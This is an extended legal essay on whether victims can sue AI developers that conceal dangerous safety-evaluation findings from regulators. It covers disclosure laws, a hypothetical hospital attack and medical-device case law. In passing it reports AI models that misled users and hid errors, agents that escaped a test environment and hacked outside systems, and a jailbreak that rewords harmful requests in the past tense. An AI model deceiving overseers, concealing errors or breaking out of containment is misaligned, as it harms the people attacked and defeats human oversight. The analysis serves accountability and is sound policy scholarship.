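# Counterfactual causation and liability for concealing AI safety evaluation results

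## The legal problem and a worked example

A company tests an AI model, finds that it is dangerous, and conceals the result from the public authority that should have received it. The model later contributes to harming someone, who sues the company for compensation. To win, the victim must usually show that the harm would not have happened if the company had reported the result, which depends on what officials would have done with information they never received. Lawyers use the term *counterfactual* for what would have happened without the wrong. The part concerning the authority's response is the *regulatory counterfactual*, and it accounts for most of the difficulty.

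*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the legal position as still uncertain, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and partly because full information about how developers manage risk is not public.

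### What safety evaluations find

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that might hurt people. The developer may give the model problems with known answers, or tell it to break into a simulated computer network. In red-teaming, people or automated systems look for weaknesses as an adversary would. From here on, *evaluation finding* means a result of testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or for weak safeguards.

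The capabilities that testers look for include skill at cyber attacks, knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, and the ability to act without supervision, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Behaviour is separate from capability. One model may be able to write a computer worm but never do so unless a user asks, while another may mislead its users without being told to. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of the second kind, including models that hid errors, as reported in The Irish Times' *You do not answer to corporations or governments* (2026). Findings about safeguards concern the refusals and filters meant to keep malicious users from misusing a capable model. Simple rewording can defeat these safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions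 researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

Many findings are less definite than these examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records that some developers have warned only that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. Such a warning gives a regulator something to act on, though how much is debatable.

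### Why the developer is often the only one who knows

Before release, a model and most of the tests on it exist only inside the company. Developers know which safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal evaluations, and they leave much of this undisclosed. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and security. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that, as a result, safety claims are checked largely by the companies themselves or by outside evaluators they hire.

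Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators can often only put questions to the model and read its answers, with limited information about how it works and only days to finish. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer may or may not show outside evaluators its internal results, and without those results an evaluator can easily miss a danger that the company's own staff have already found.

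Outside testing also tends to depend on the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to British testers in September 2026. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that OpenAI would withhold new models too. AISI still published results on 1 December for two OpenAI models, which it had tested with their cyber safeguards switched off. Such testing is hard to arrange without the company's help.

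Governments sometimes have their own evaluation findings. British and American testers assessed the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the authority already knew what a developer left out, the developer can contest liability by arguing that the omission made no difference.

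### Not testing, silence, selection and falsehood

*Concealment* here means withholding, omitting or falsifying a finding that the developer has and must disclose. The next section covers which statutes impose such a duty. The developer may send the authority nothing, a report that leaves out the bad result, or an untrue report. An authority can also remain ignorant of a danger because the developer never ran the test. That may well be careless, but it falls outside the definition. A victim who complains of it has to imagine a test, its result and then a report, whereas in a concealment case the result already exists in the company's files.

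Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer didn't test a model or tested it and kept silent about the results. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A missing assessment of this kind might never have been done, or might have been done and kept internal. Only internal records would show which, and a victim normally sees those only after suing, if at all.

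Researchers focus most on selective reporting. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably in model cards, the summary documents that accompany many releases. A proposed reporting template, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), has developers state whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and whether the results they do report come from the released version. The second disclosure catches reports that mislead readers even though every sentence is true. This evidence does not prove that developers hide dangerous findings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes selective testing and disclosure as an existing problem, but only as a possible future one in safety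 contexts.

A false report is the clearest wrong, and it may also expose the developer to a fraud claim. But whether the developer stayed silent, reported selectively or reported falsely, the court tests causation the same way, by asking what would have happened if the regulator had received the true finding.

### What a negligence claim requires

The usual route to compensation is to sue for negligence, which is a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2001) found that every US state, with perhaps two exceptions, breaks negligence into four elements: duty, breach, causation and injury. *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (For The Defense, 2010) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, splits causation in two, which makes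 five things to prove.

*Duty* is a legal obligation to take care towards the person who was hurt. American law imposes a general duty of reasonable care towards everyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk, and van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that AI developers already owe this duty. It is much less clear whether a victim can also rely on a duty to report to a regulator.

*Breach* means falling short of the care a reasonable person would have taken. Following industry practice is some evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

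To establish *causation in fact*, courts normally ask whether the wrong made a difference. The teaching outline in Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* states the test as whether the plaintiff would have escaped the harm if the defendant had done what a reasonable person would have done. Courts accept a looser link in a few situations.

*Scope of liability*, which American lawyers also call proximate cause, limits which harms a wrongdoer must pay for, even among those it caused. Under the Restatement, a wrongdoer is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. In the English case Khan v Meadows (2021), a woman asked her doctor whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and the doctor carelessly let her believe that she did not. She had a son with both haemophilia and autism. With correct advice she would have ended the pregnancy,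 so the mistake was a factual cause of both sets of costs. But the UK Supreme Court held the doctor liable only for the costs of the haemophilia, because that was the risk the doctor had to advise on.

*Damage* is a loss that the law recognises. Physical injury and damage to property readily qualify, but the law protects more narrowly against other kinds of loss.

English judges now often arrange the same issues differently. Khan v Meadows sets out six questions, which the Commercial Court's *Scope of Duty in 2024* (2024) reproduces. The court first asks whether the harm is of a kind that can support a claim, then which risks the duty covered, before turning to breach and factual causation. After causation, it returns to scope and asks whether each item of loss is closely enough connected to the subject of the duty. The early scope question may be awkward for a concealment claim, because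 the court must decide what a duty to inform a regulator is for and whose losses it exists to prevent.

The claimant must prove all this on the *balance of probabilities*, which US courts call the preponderance of the evidence. Each disputed fact must be more likely than not, meaning its probability must be above 0.5. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the claimant loses. This standard is far below the one for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. It is also all-or-nothing. A judge who thinks a past event 51% likely treats it as having happened, but at 49% treats it as not having happened. That is tolerable for questions such as whether an engineer read a test result on a certain day, because they have a true answer and witnesses and emails provide evidence about it.

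### The hospital example

The rest of the analysis uses one hypothetical case. A developer tests a new model before release and finds that it can carry out most of an attack on a hospital network. The developer must report such findings to a regulator, but it files a report that omits this one. The regulator raises no objection, the developer releases the model, and criminals use it to attack a hospital. The hospital loses $100 million and sues the developer.

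The invented test result is plausible. In April 2026 AISI described a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how well the model would do against a well-defended target. By December the invented finding looked almost modest, because in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) both models took over a better protected simulated network in every completed run.

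The sum is also realistic. Thompson (2025), chief information officer of Ireland's health service, put the total cost of the cyber attack on that service at €102,099,792. SC Media reported that a 2021 ransomware attack cost the San Diego hospital group Scripps Health an estimated $112.7 million, including $91.6 million in lost revenue. Criminals have also begun to use AI in such attacks. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) describes an attack on a group of British schools that combined human and AI effort.

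One real difficulty the example assumes away. Victims of an AI-assisted crime may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. Here the hospital can prove that the criminals used this model. What remains uncertain is the course of events after an honest report, and three probabilities describe it:

- 0.7 that the regulator, if told of the finding, would have acted before release, by ordering the developer to hold the model back or fix it.
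- 0.8 that this order would have stopped the criminals' use of the model.
- 0.75 that the criminals, so blocked, would not have done the same harm by other means.

The figures are made up. Nobody has measured anything like them, and experts in a real case would disagree about every one. A court can multiply them because each after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 0.8 applies only if the regulator has acted, and the 0.75 only if its order has also worked. If A is the regulator acting, B is the order stopping this use and C is the criminals finding no substitute, then P(A) = 0.7, P(B | A) = 0.8 and P(C | A and B) = 0.75.

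An ordinary defect case has a shorter causal chain. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the car would still have hit the pedestrian with working brakes, and engineers can calculate the stopping distance. The driver's reactions may complicate matters, but no official's decision lies between the faulty part and the injury.

The hospital could try to bring its case closer to that pattern by arguing that a developer with this test result should have held the model back or fixed it without being ordered to. Causation would then not depend on how the regulator would have responded. But that is a claim about careless release, and the developer may reply that its safeguards were reasonable by the standards of the time. A concealment claim rests on the omission from the report, which can harm the hospital only through what the report's reader fails to do.

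In the example, that reader never saw the finding, so it didn't ask for a second test or draft an order. Its staff had nothing to discuss, so no memorandum records which way they were leaning. The legal question is what a victim must prove about a decision that nobody made.

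## What AI developers must disclose and what regulators can do about it

The regulator in the hospital example was entitled to the finding and could hold the model back. Real authorities often lack one or both of these powers. A court asking what officials would have done must first establish what the law let them see and do. California, New York and Illinois have given their officials the power to receive information and to fine developers. The European Union has given the European Commission both of those powers, as well as the power to delay or withdraw a model.

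### California

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the other two states copied most of it. It covers frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results by the time they release a new model.

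The developer publishes that summary on its website and doesn't need an official to approve it. The state receives much less. The developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that hid the hospital finding in California would therefore most likely be leaving it out of a public document.

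The developer might also argue that the law never required it to disclose the finding because the finding didn't show a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model escaping its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A model that can carry out most of a hospital attack could plausibly kill more than 50 people if someone used it against many hospitals at once. But the developer could reply that criminals who direct a model are overseeing it. The hospital's $100 million loss doesn't settle whether the risk was catastrophic, because the definition concerns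 the risk that was foreseeable beforehand.

Redaction gives the developer another defence. The developer may redact the published summary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Details of how a model attacks hospitals are an obvious candidate. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The statute does not require it to send the unredacted version to the state automatically. A lawful redaction could therefore leave officials knowing as little as an unlawful omission would, although the stored original may later help a victim prove what the company knew.

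SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A summary that described the reassuring tests but omitted the hospital result could break this rule. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies. The statute gives the office no power to make a developer delay, change or withdraw a model.

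### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definitions and mostly California's duties, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they have reason to believe one has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write rules adding reporting requirements, so it could perhaps start collecting test results directly. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, so causation remains open to dispute.

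A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which covers names, addresses, owners and contact details. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act contains no ground for rejecting a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models posing certain risks. The amended act dropped that bar. Similarly, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and later signed SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis running to June 2026, found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that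 mirrored industry practice became law. A developer could use this history in court, because a judge will find it harder to assume that officials would have blocked a model if lawmakers considered giving them that power and left it out.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 72-hour deadline, penalties and filing requirement as New York's, but incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor can examine unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and other internal records it reasonably needs. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

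An auditor might well find a result that the developer left out, but its job is to check whether the company complied with the law, and it has no authority over the model. The developer must send the state a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Audits happen once a year, so the hospital attack could easily happen before the next one.

### The European Union

The hospital example is closest to European law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office.

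The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply with the AI Act. It is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. Signatories agree to give the AI Office a report on the model's risks, including evaluation results, by the time they put the model on the market. Offensive cyber capability is one of four risks they must always assess, so the developer could hardly claim that the hospital finding fell outside the report. Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other harms.

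The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

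Even so, the timing differs from the example. The AI Act doesn't require a provider to get permission before releasing a model. The AI Office may receive the report on release day, and the Code sometimes allows the full report to arrive up to 15 business days later. The Commission may then ask questions, run its own evaluation and discuss remedies with the provider before ordering anything. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Criminals could use the model throughout this process. If the developer had released the model's weights for anyone to download, a later recall would not remove the copies. A European victim would therefore have a better case that the authority would eventually have acted than that it would have acted in time.

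| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| Test results | Summary on website by release | Summary on website by release | Summary on website by release | Report to AI Office, normally by release |
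| Internal-use risks | Summary to emergency office, normally quarterly | Summary to financial services office, normally quarterly | Summary to emergency agency, normally quarterly | No separate quarterly summary |
| Incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Forbidden statements | Materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
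| Power to delay or withdraw a model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Main maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

The New York and Illinois acts do not let private individuals sue for breaches. California's act does not expressly bar such suits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, but that does not necessarily help a victim.

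### Where no authority can stop a release

In the example, 0.7 was the probability that the regulator, once told, would have ordered the developer to withhold or fix the model. Under the three state laws, the office receiving the reports cannot give that order, so the victim has to show that the disclosure would have moved someone else to act. The law firm Akerman similarly says that the Illinois law requires transparency and then leaves judgement to the public and other actors.

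Disclosure might have led businesses to refuse to buy the model, and the developer might then have fixed it to keep them as customers. A boycott alone would have done little to stop the criminals, who needed only an account of their own. The hospital could also say that it would have read the published summary and strengthened its network. That argument has fewer causal steps, but few hospitals follow the release documents of AI models, and one that did would already have read about other models with similar skills.

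Insurers have more direct leverage. The developer's liability insurer could have demanded better safeguards as a condition of cover, and the hospital's insurer could have demanded better defences. To make this argument, the victim would want evidence from an underwriter that similar findings had changed its terms before. Press coverage might have put pressure on any of these parties, but it adds a step to the causal chain because one of them would still have had to respond.

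The Attorney General could also have sued. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, and California's unfair competition statute lets a judge order a business to stop unlawful practices. A victim relying on this argument must show that the Attorney General would have sued and that a judge would have granted the order before the attack.

It may be easiest to show that the developer itself would have acted differently. If it had had to publish that its model could attack hospitals, it might have delayed the release until it had a fix. SB 53 adds some pressure because it requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the framework promised extra safeguards at that level of capability, an honest summary would have exposed the company to a penalty for releasing the model without them. Evidence of what the developer would have done would also be easier to get than evidence about an official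 who never saw the finding, since the company's executives may have discussed in writing what to do.

A legislature is the slowest route, and 2026 provided a rough measurement of how slow.

### How disclosure worked in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the hack to be below the reporting threshold in SB 53. That position fits the law's wording, which counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

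OpenAI did report the escape to the EU AI Office, so an event that fell outside one disclosure regime still reached the authority in another. This matters to a victim choosing where to sue and which regulator's hypothetical response to rely on. However, the reach of the EU rules is also uncertain. The AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that some lawyers think the exemption covers this kind of testing.

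An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The short American deadlines would probably not have applied, because a breach that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage is unlikely to be a critical safety incident in any of the three states.

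Both cases concern incidents, where something had already gone wrong outside the company. An evaluation finding is easier to keep quiet because there is no hacked company to notice it. Governments can miss a breach of their own systems for three months, so they can't be expected to discover an unreported test result on their own.

As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have penalised a developer for breaching one of these disclosure duties. The closest case is California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes claims under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused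 to give full details and answered subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted messages. The state wants an order against the alleged practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations, and that the suit singled it out over a problem common to every major laboratory.

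The Commission has moved at a similar speed. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Californian suit came four months after the hack, and the reported European plan came nearly five months after it. By early December, neither had led to an order holding back a model. These are among the first observations of how officials act once they know about a danger from a frontier model, and they suggest that a 0.7 probability of an order before release is too high. But officials might respond faster to a clear warning about hospitals than to an incident that was already over.

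The legislative response took about as long. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Lawmakers introduced two major bills on 7 December. This sequence supports the claim that disclosure can prompt a legislature to act. But after almost five months there were only bills, and a victim relying on legislation would usually be harmed long before a statute took effect.

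*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents slow learning as part of SB 53's design. It describes the law as relying on companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, letting public bodies check their claims, and using what is learned to inform later policy. It also calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A developer could cite the aim of informing later policy in its defence, because if a duty exists mainly for that purpose, breaching it does not obviously deprive anyone of immediate protection.

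### Whether Congress will displace the state laws

All of this assumes that the state duties survive. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a federal statute that displaces them, and the Trump administration wants it to do so. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order against state AI regulation that, among other things, directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The White House followed it in March 2026 with a policy framework for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would preempt state rules (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). Two earlier attempts at preemption in Congress had failed.

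An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Illinois lawmakers still sent their bill to the governor six months after this one was issued. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law displacing the three acts.

A federal law replacing the three states' laws might keep much of their content. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes it as an effort to turn the three states' regime into federal law and add a product-safety compliance system. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's rules for frontier models are the most important part for many companies.

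SB 53 already allows for a shift to federal regulation. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet an equally strict federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's. If a federal official became the proper recipient of the finding, the counterfactual would also change, because a court would have to ask what that official would have done with the powers Congress had granted.

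### Proposals for a power to block

Several proposals from late 2026 would bring American law closer to the hospital example. In a November essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed federal legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his plan laboratories would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

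In the hospital example, the developer found the danger after training the model, so an order against further training would have protected the hospital only if it also kept the existing model from the public. The outside testing and the resident evaluators might have mattered more, since either could have revealed the finding regardless of what the developer chose to report.

California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require AI companies to have evaluators working inside them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill would lower the threshold for covered models to 10^25 operations and treat AI self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. It also has a section on emergency shutdown, a kind of power SB 53 lacks. The state's Department of Justice and Attorney General, whose office would probably enforce the bill, are co-sponsoring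 it.

SB 27, introduced the same day, aims mainly to slow AI development. As Mowshowitz describes it, the bill would cap the share of computing power that laboratories use for AI research, require minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. The government could adjust the limits over time. Delaying a model's use for research inside the company would not by itself keep criminals from using the released version. Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

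None of these is law, and a court judging a harm from 2026 would have to use the powers that officials held then. If AB 1 passes, later victims could name an authority able to stop a model and, after a few years, point to times when that authority had stopped one. But a developer with evaluators on its premises could more easily argue that its omission made no difference.

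## Whether victims can sue over a duty owed to a regulator

A developer that hides a finding from a regulator has broken a duty to the regulator, but the hospital was not part of that relationship. Before considering what an honest report would have changed, a court must therefore decide whether the developer also owed the hospital a duty when it filed the report. If it did not, the hospital loses even if it can prove causation.

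No court appears to have decided whether victims can sue an AI developer over a duty it owes to a regulator. American courts have argued about the same question for 25 years in cases on medical devices, whose manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about risks and injuries.

### Fraud on a federal agency

The leading decision is Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee (2001, reproduced on FindLaw). The manufacturer AcroMed wanted to sell a bone-screw device for spinal surgery, and the FDA turned it down twice. AcroMed and its consultant, the Buckman Company, then split the device into plates and screws and applied to sell them for the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA cleared them for that use in February 1986. Surgeons still put them into spines, because doctors may legally use a cleared device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed.

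Patients with spinal injuries said that Buckman had lied to the FDA about what the screws were for. They argued that if Buckman had told the truth, the FDA would not have cleared the screws and nobody would have implanted them. The hospital makes the same kind of argument about an AI model.

The Supreme Court held that federal law displaced the patients' claim by implied preemption, meaning that the claim conflicted with a federal scheme although no statute expressly ruled it out. It did not decide whether the patients were right about the FDA. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that federal law governs the relationship between a federal agency and a company it regulates from beginning to end, so states have no traditional role in policing it. Congress had given the FDA power to respond to fraud by investigating, seeking injunctions and penalties, seizing devices and pursuing prosecutions.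 The agency chooses among these remedies while trying both to keep devices safe and to get useful ones to patients quickly. Rehnquist thought lawsuits under the laws of fifty states would upset that balance. Some companies might not apply for approval of a device with valuable uses the agency had not reviewed, and others would send the FDA "a deluge of information that the Agency neither wants nor needs".

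The Court contrasted Buckman with an earlier case about a faulty pacemaker part. The patient in that case claimed that the manufacturer had been careless in making it, and state law would recognise that claim with or without federal rules. In Buckman, the federal disclosure rules were "a critical element" of the claim. An AI victim's claim over careless release is closer to the pacemaker patient's, while a claim over an omission from a report is closer to that of the bone-screw patients in Buckman.

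Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that the patients should lose, but for lack of causation. The FDA knew about the alleged fraud and had left the screws on the market, so the patients could not prove that, without the fraud, it would have kept the screws off the market. Stevens would have decided differently if the agency had itself found the fraud and removed the product, because the claim would then not rest on "speculation as to the FDA's behavior in a counterfactual situation". He objected that the majority's rule left victims without a remedy even in that case.

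Under Stevens's approach, which only two justices took, the hospital would have a strong case if the regulator withdrew the model as soon as it learned of the missing result. The case would be weaker if the regulator took no action, although the developer might have fixed the problem by then. Judges do sometimes decide what the FDA would have done, as the Supreme Court later required in Merck v. Albrecht (2019), so the difficulty of that question cannot by itself explain why the patients in Buckman had no claim.

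### Unreported injuries from medical devices

Buckman dealt with statements made to get a device onto the market. Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must also tell the FDA when the device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Patients have sued manufacturers that did not file these adverse event reports.

Patients rely on this theory partly because they have few others. The federal device statute forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. If a device has been through the FDA's full approval process, a patient therefore cannot sue the manufacturer for failing to give doctors a stronger warning than the FDA required. A suit over a failure to file a required report avoids that obstacle, because the failure breaks a federal rule. But under Buckman, a violation of a federal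 rule is not enough by itself for a patient to sue. Judges say this leaves a "narrow gap" for suits over conduct that violates federal law and that state law independently treats as a wrong.

The federal appeals courts disagree about whether federal law preempts a claim over an unfiled report. In Hughes v. Boston Scientific (2011) the Fifth Circuit allowed such a claim, assuming that state law recognised it. In Stengel v. Medtronic (2013) the Ninth Circuit allowed another after concluding that Arizona's law on warnings could cover a warning to the FDA. Bexis (2025), a defence-side blogger, lists precedents against these claims in the Third, Sixth, Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits. The list omits some decisions that favour patients, and the lower courts may therefore be more evenly divided than it suggests. The Third Circuit's precedent concerned reports to the Federal Aviation Administration,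 so at least one court has already applied Buckman outside medicine.

Much of the disagreement is about state law. The Second Circuit observed in 2021 that many of these decisions barely discussed whether the state in question imposed a duty to inform a regulator. Only a state's own courts can settle that, and Arizona's highest court had already said that the Ninth Circuit was wrong about Arizona law.

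### Why Arizona rejected the claim

Raymond Conklin had a Medtronic pump implanted in 2008 to deliver pain medication. After hip surgery in 2013, he suffered a permanent injury, allegedly because the pump delivered too much of the drug. The lawsuit alleged that the FDA had already written to Medtronic about adverse events the company had failed to report. In *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), Justice Pelander wrote for a unanimous Arizona Supreme Court that federal law preempted the claim.

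The court first considered whether Arizona tort law required Medtronic to tell the FDA anything. It assumed, for the sake of argument, that adverse event reports count as warnings. Arizona requires manufacturers to warn the people who use their products. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a drug or medical device can warn the patient's doctor instead, because the doctor will pass on what the patient needs to know. The doctrine covers people who prescribe or provide care, and the FDA does neither. Reporting to the FDA would not have met Medtronic's duty to warn Conklin, so failing to report did not breach that duty.

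Conklin's better argument relied on an older rule that a warning to a third party is enough if the manufacturer has "reasonable assurance" that it will reach the user. The court answered that nobody had extended this rule to government agencies, and that a manufacturer could have no such assurance about the FDA. The agency may publish adverse event reports but does not have to, and it puts those it publishes in an online database that patients and doctors have to search themselves. So only federal law required Medtronic to report, and only the federal government could enforce it.

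An AI developer would certainly cite this decision, but its reasoning does not fit AI well. The Arizona court treated the agency as a messenger and asked whether it would have passed on the warning. The European Commission could have protected the hospital by withdrawing the model, even if the hospital never heard why. The FDA can also withdraw a device's approval, as Pelander noted, but Conklin's case was about warnings, and the court did not analyse withdrawal as a separate source of duty.

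Under the California, New York and Illinois acts, the developer must publish its summary itself, so no official can decide to keep it private. That removes one of the court's objections but not the other, because the hospital would still have had to find the summary on the developer's website. Another problem is that product warnings go to users, who in the example were the criminals. A warning that the model was good at attacking hospitals would have made it more attractive to them.

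### California and Connecticut

California courts allow the claim that Arizona rejected. In Coleman v. Medtronic (2014), the California Court of Appeal held that a manufacturer's duty to warn can include reporting to the FDA if no other method of warning doctors and patients is available. Mentor, a breast implant manufacturer, later argued that Coleman was no longer sound because it relied on Stengel. Pigott and Tabura (2019), in *Conklin v. Medtronic, Inc*, similarly write that the Arizona court effectively invalidated Stengel. The California Court of Appeal rejected Mentor's argument in *Mize v. Mentor Worldwide LLC* (2020) because the Arizona decision was about Arizona law, which differed from California's.

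Rexina Mize received silicone breast implants from Mentor in 2000 and then developed fatigue, joint pain and memory loss. In 2016 a scan showed that the implants had ruptured, and some of her symptoms went away after she had them removed. Mize alleged that Mentor had poorly conducted the six follow-up studies that the FDA required when it approved the implants in 2006, and had reported them incompletely. She said that if Mentor had reported fully, the FDA would have put the information in its public database, her doctors would have read it and told her, and she would have had the implants removed sooner.

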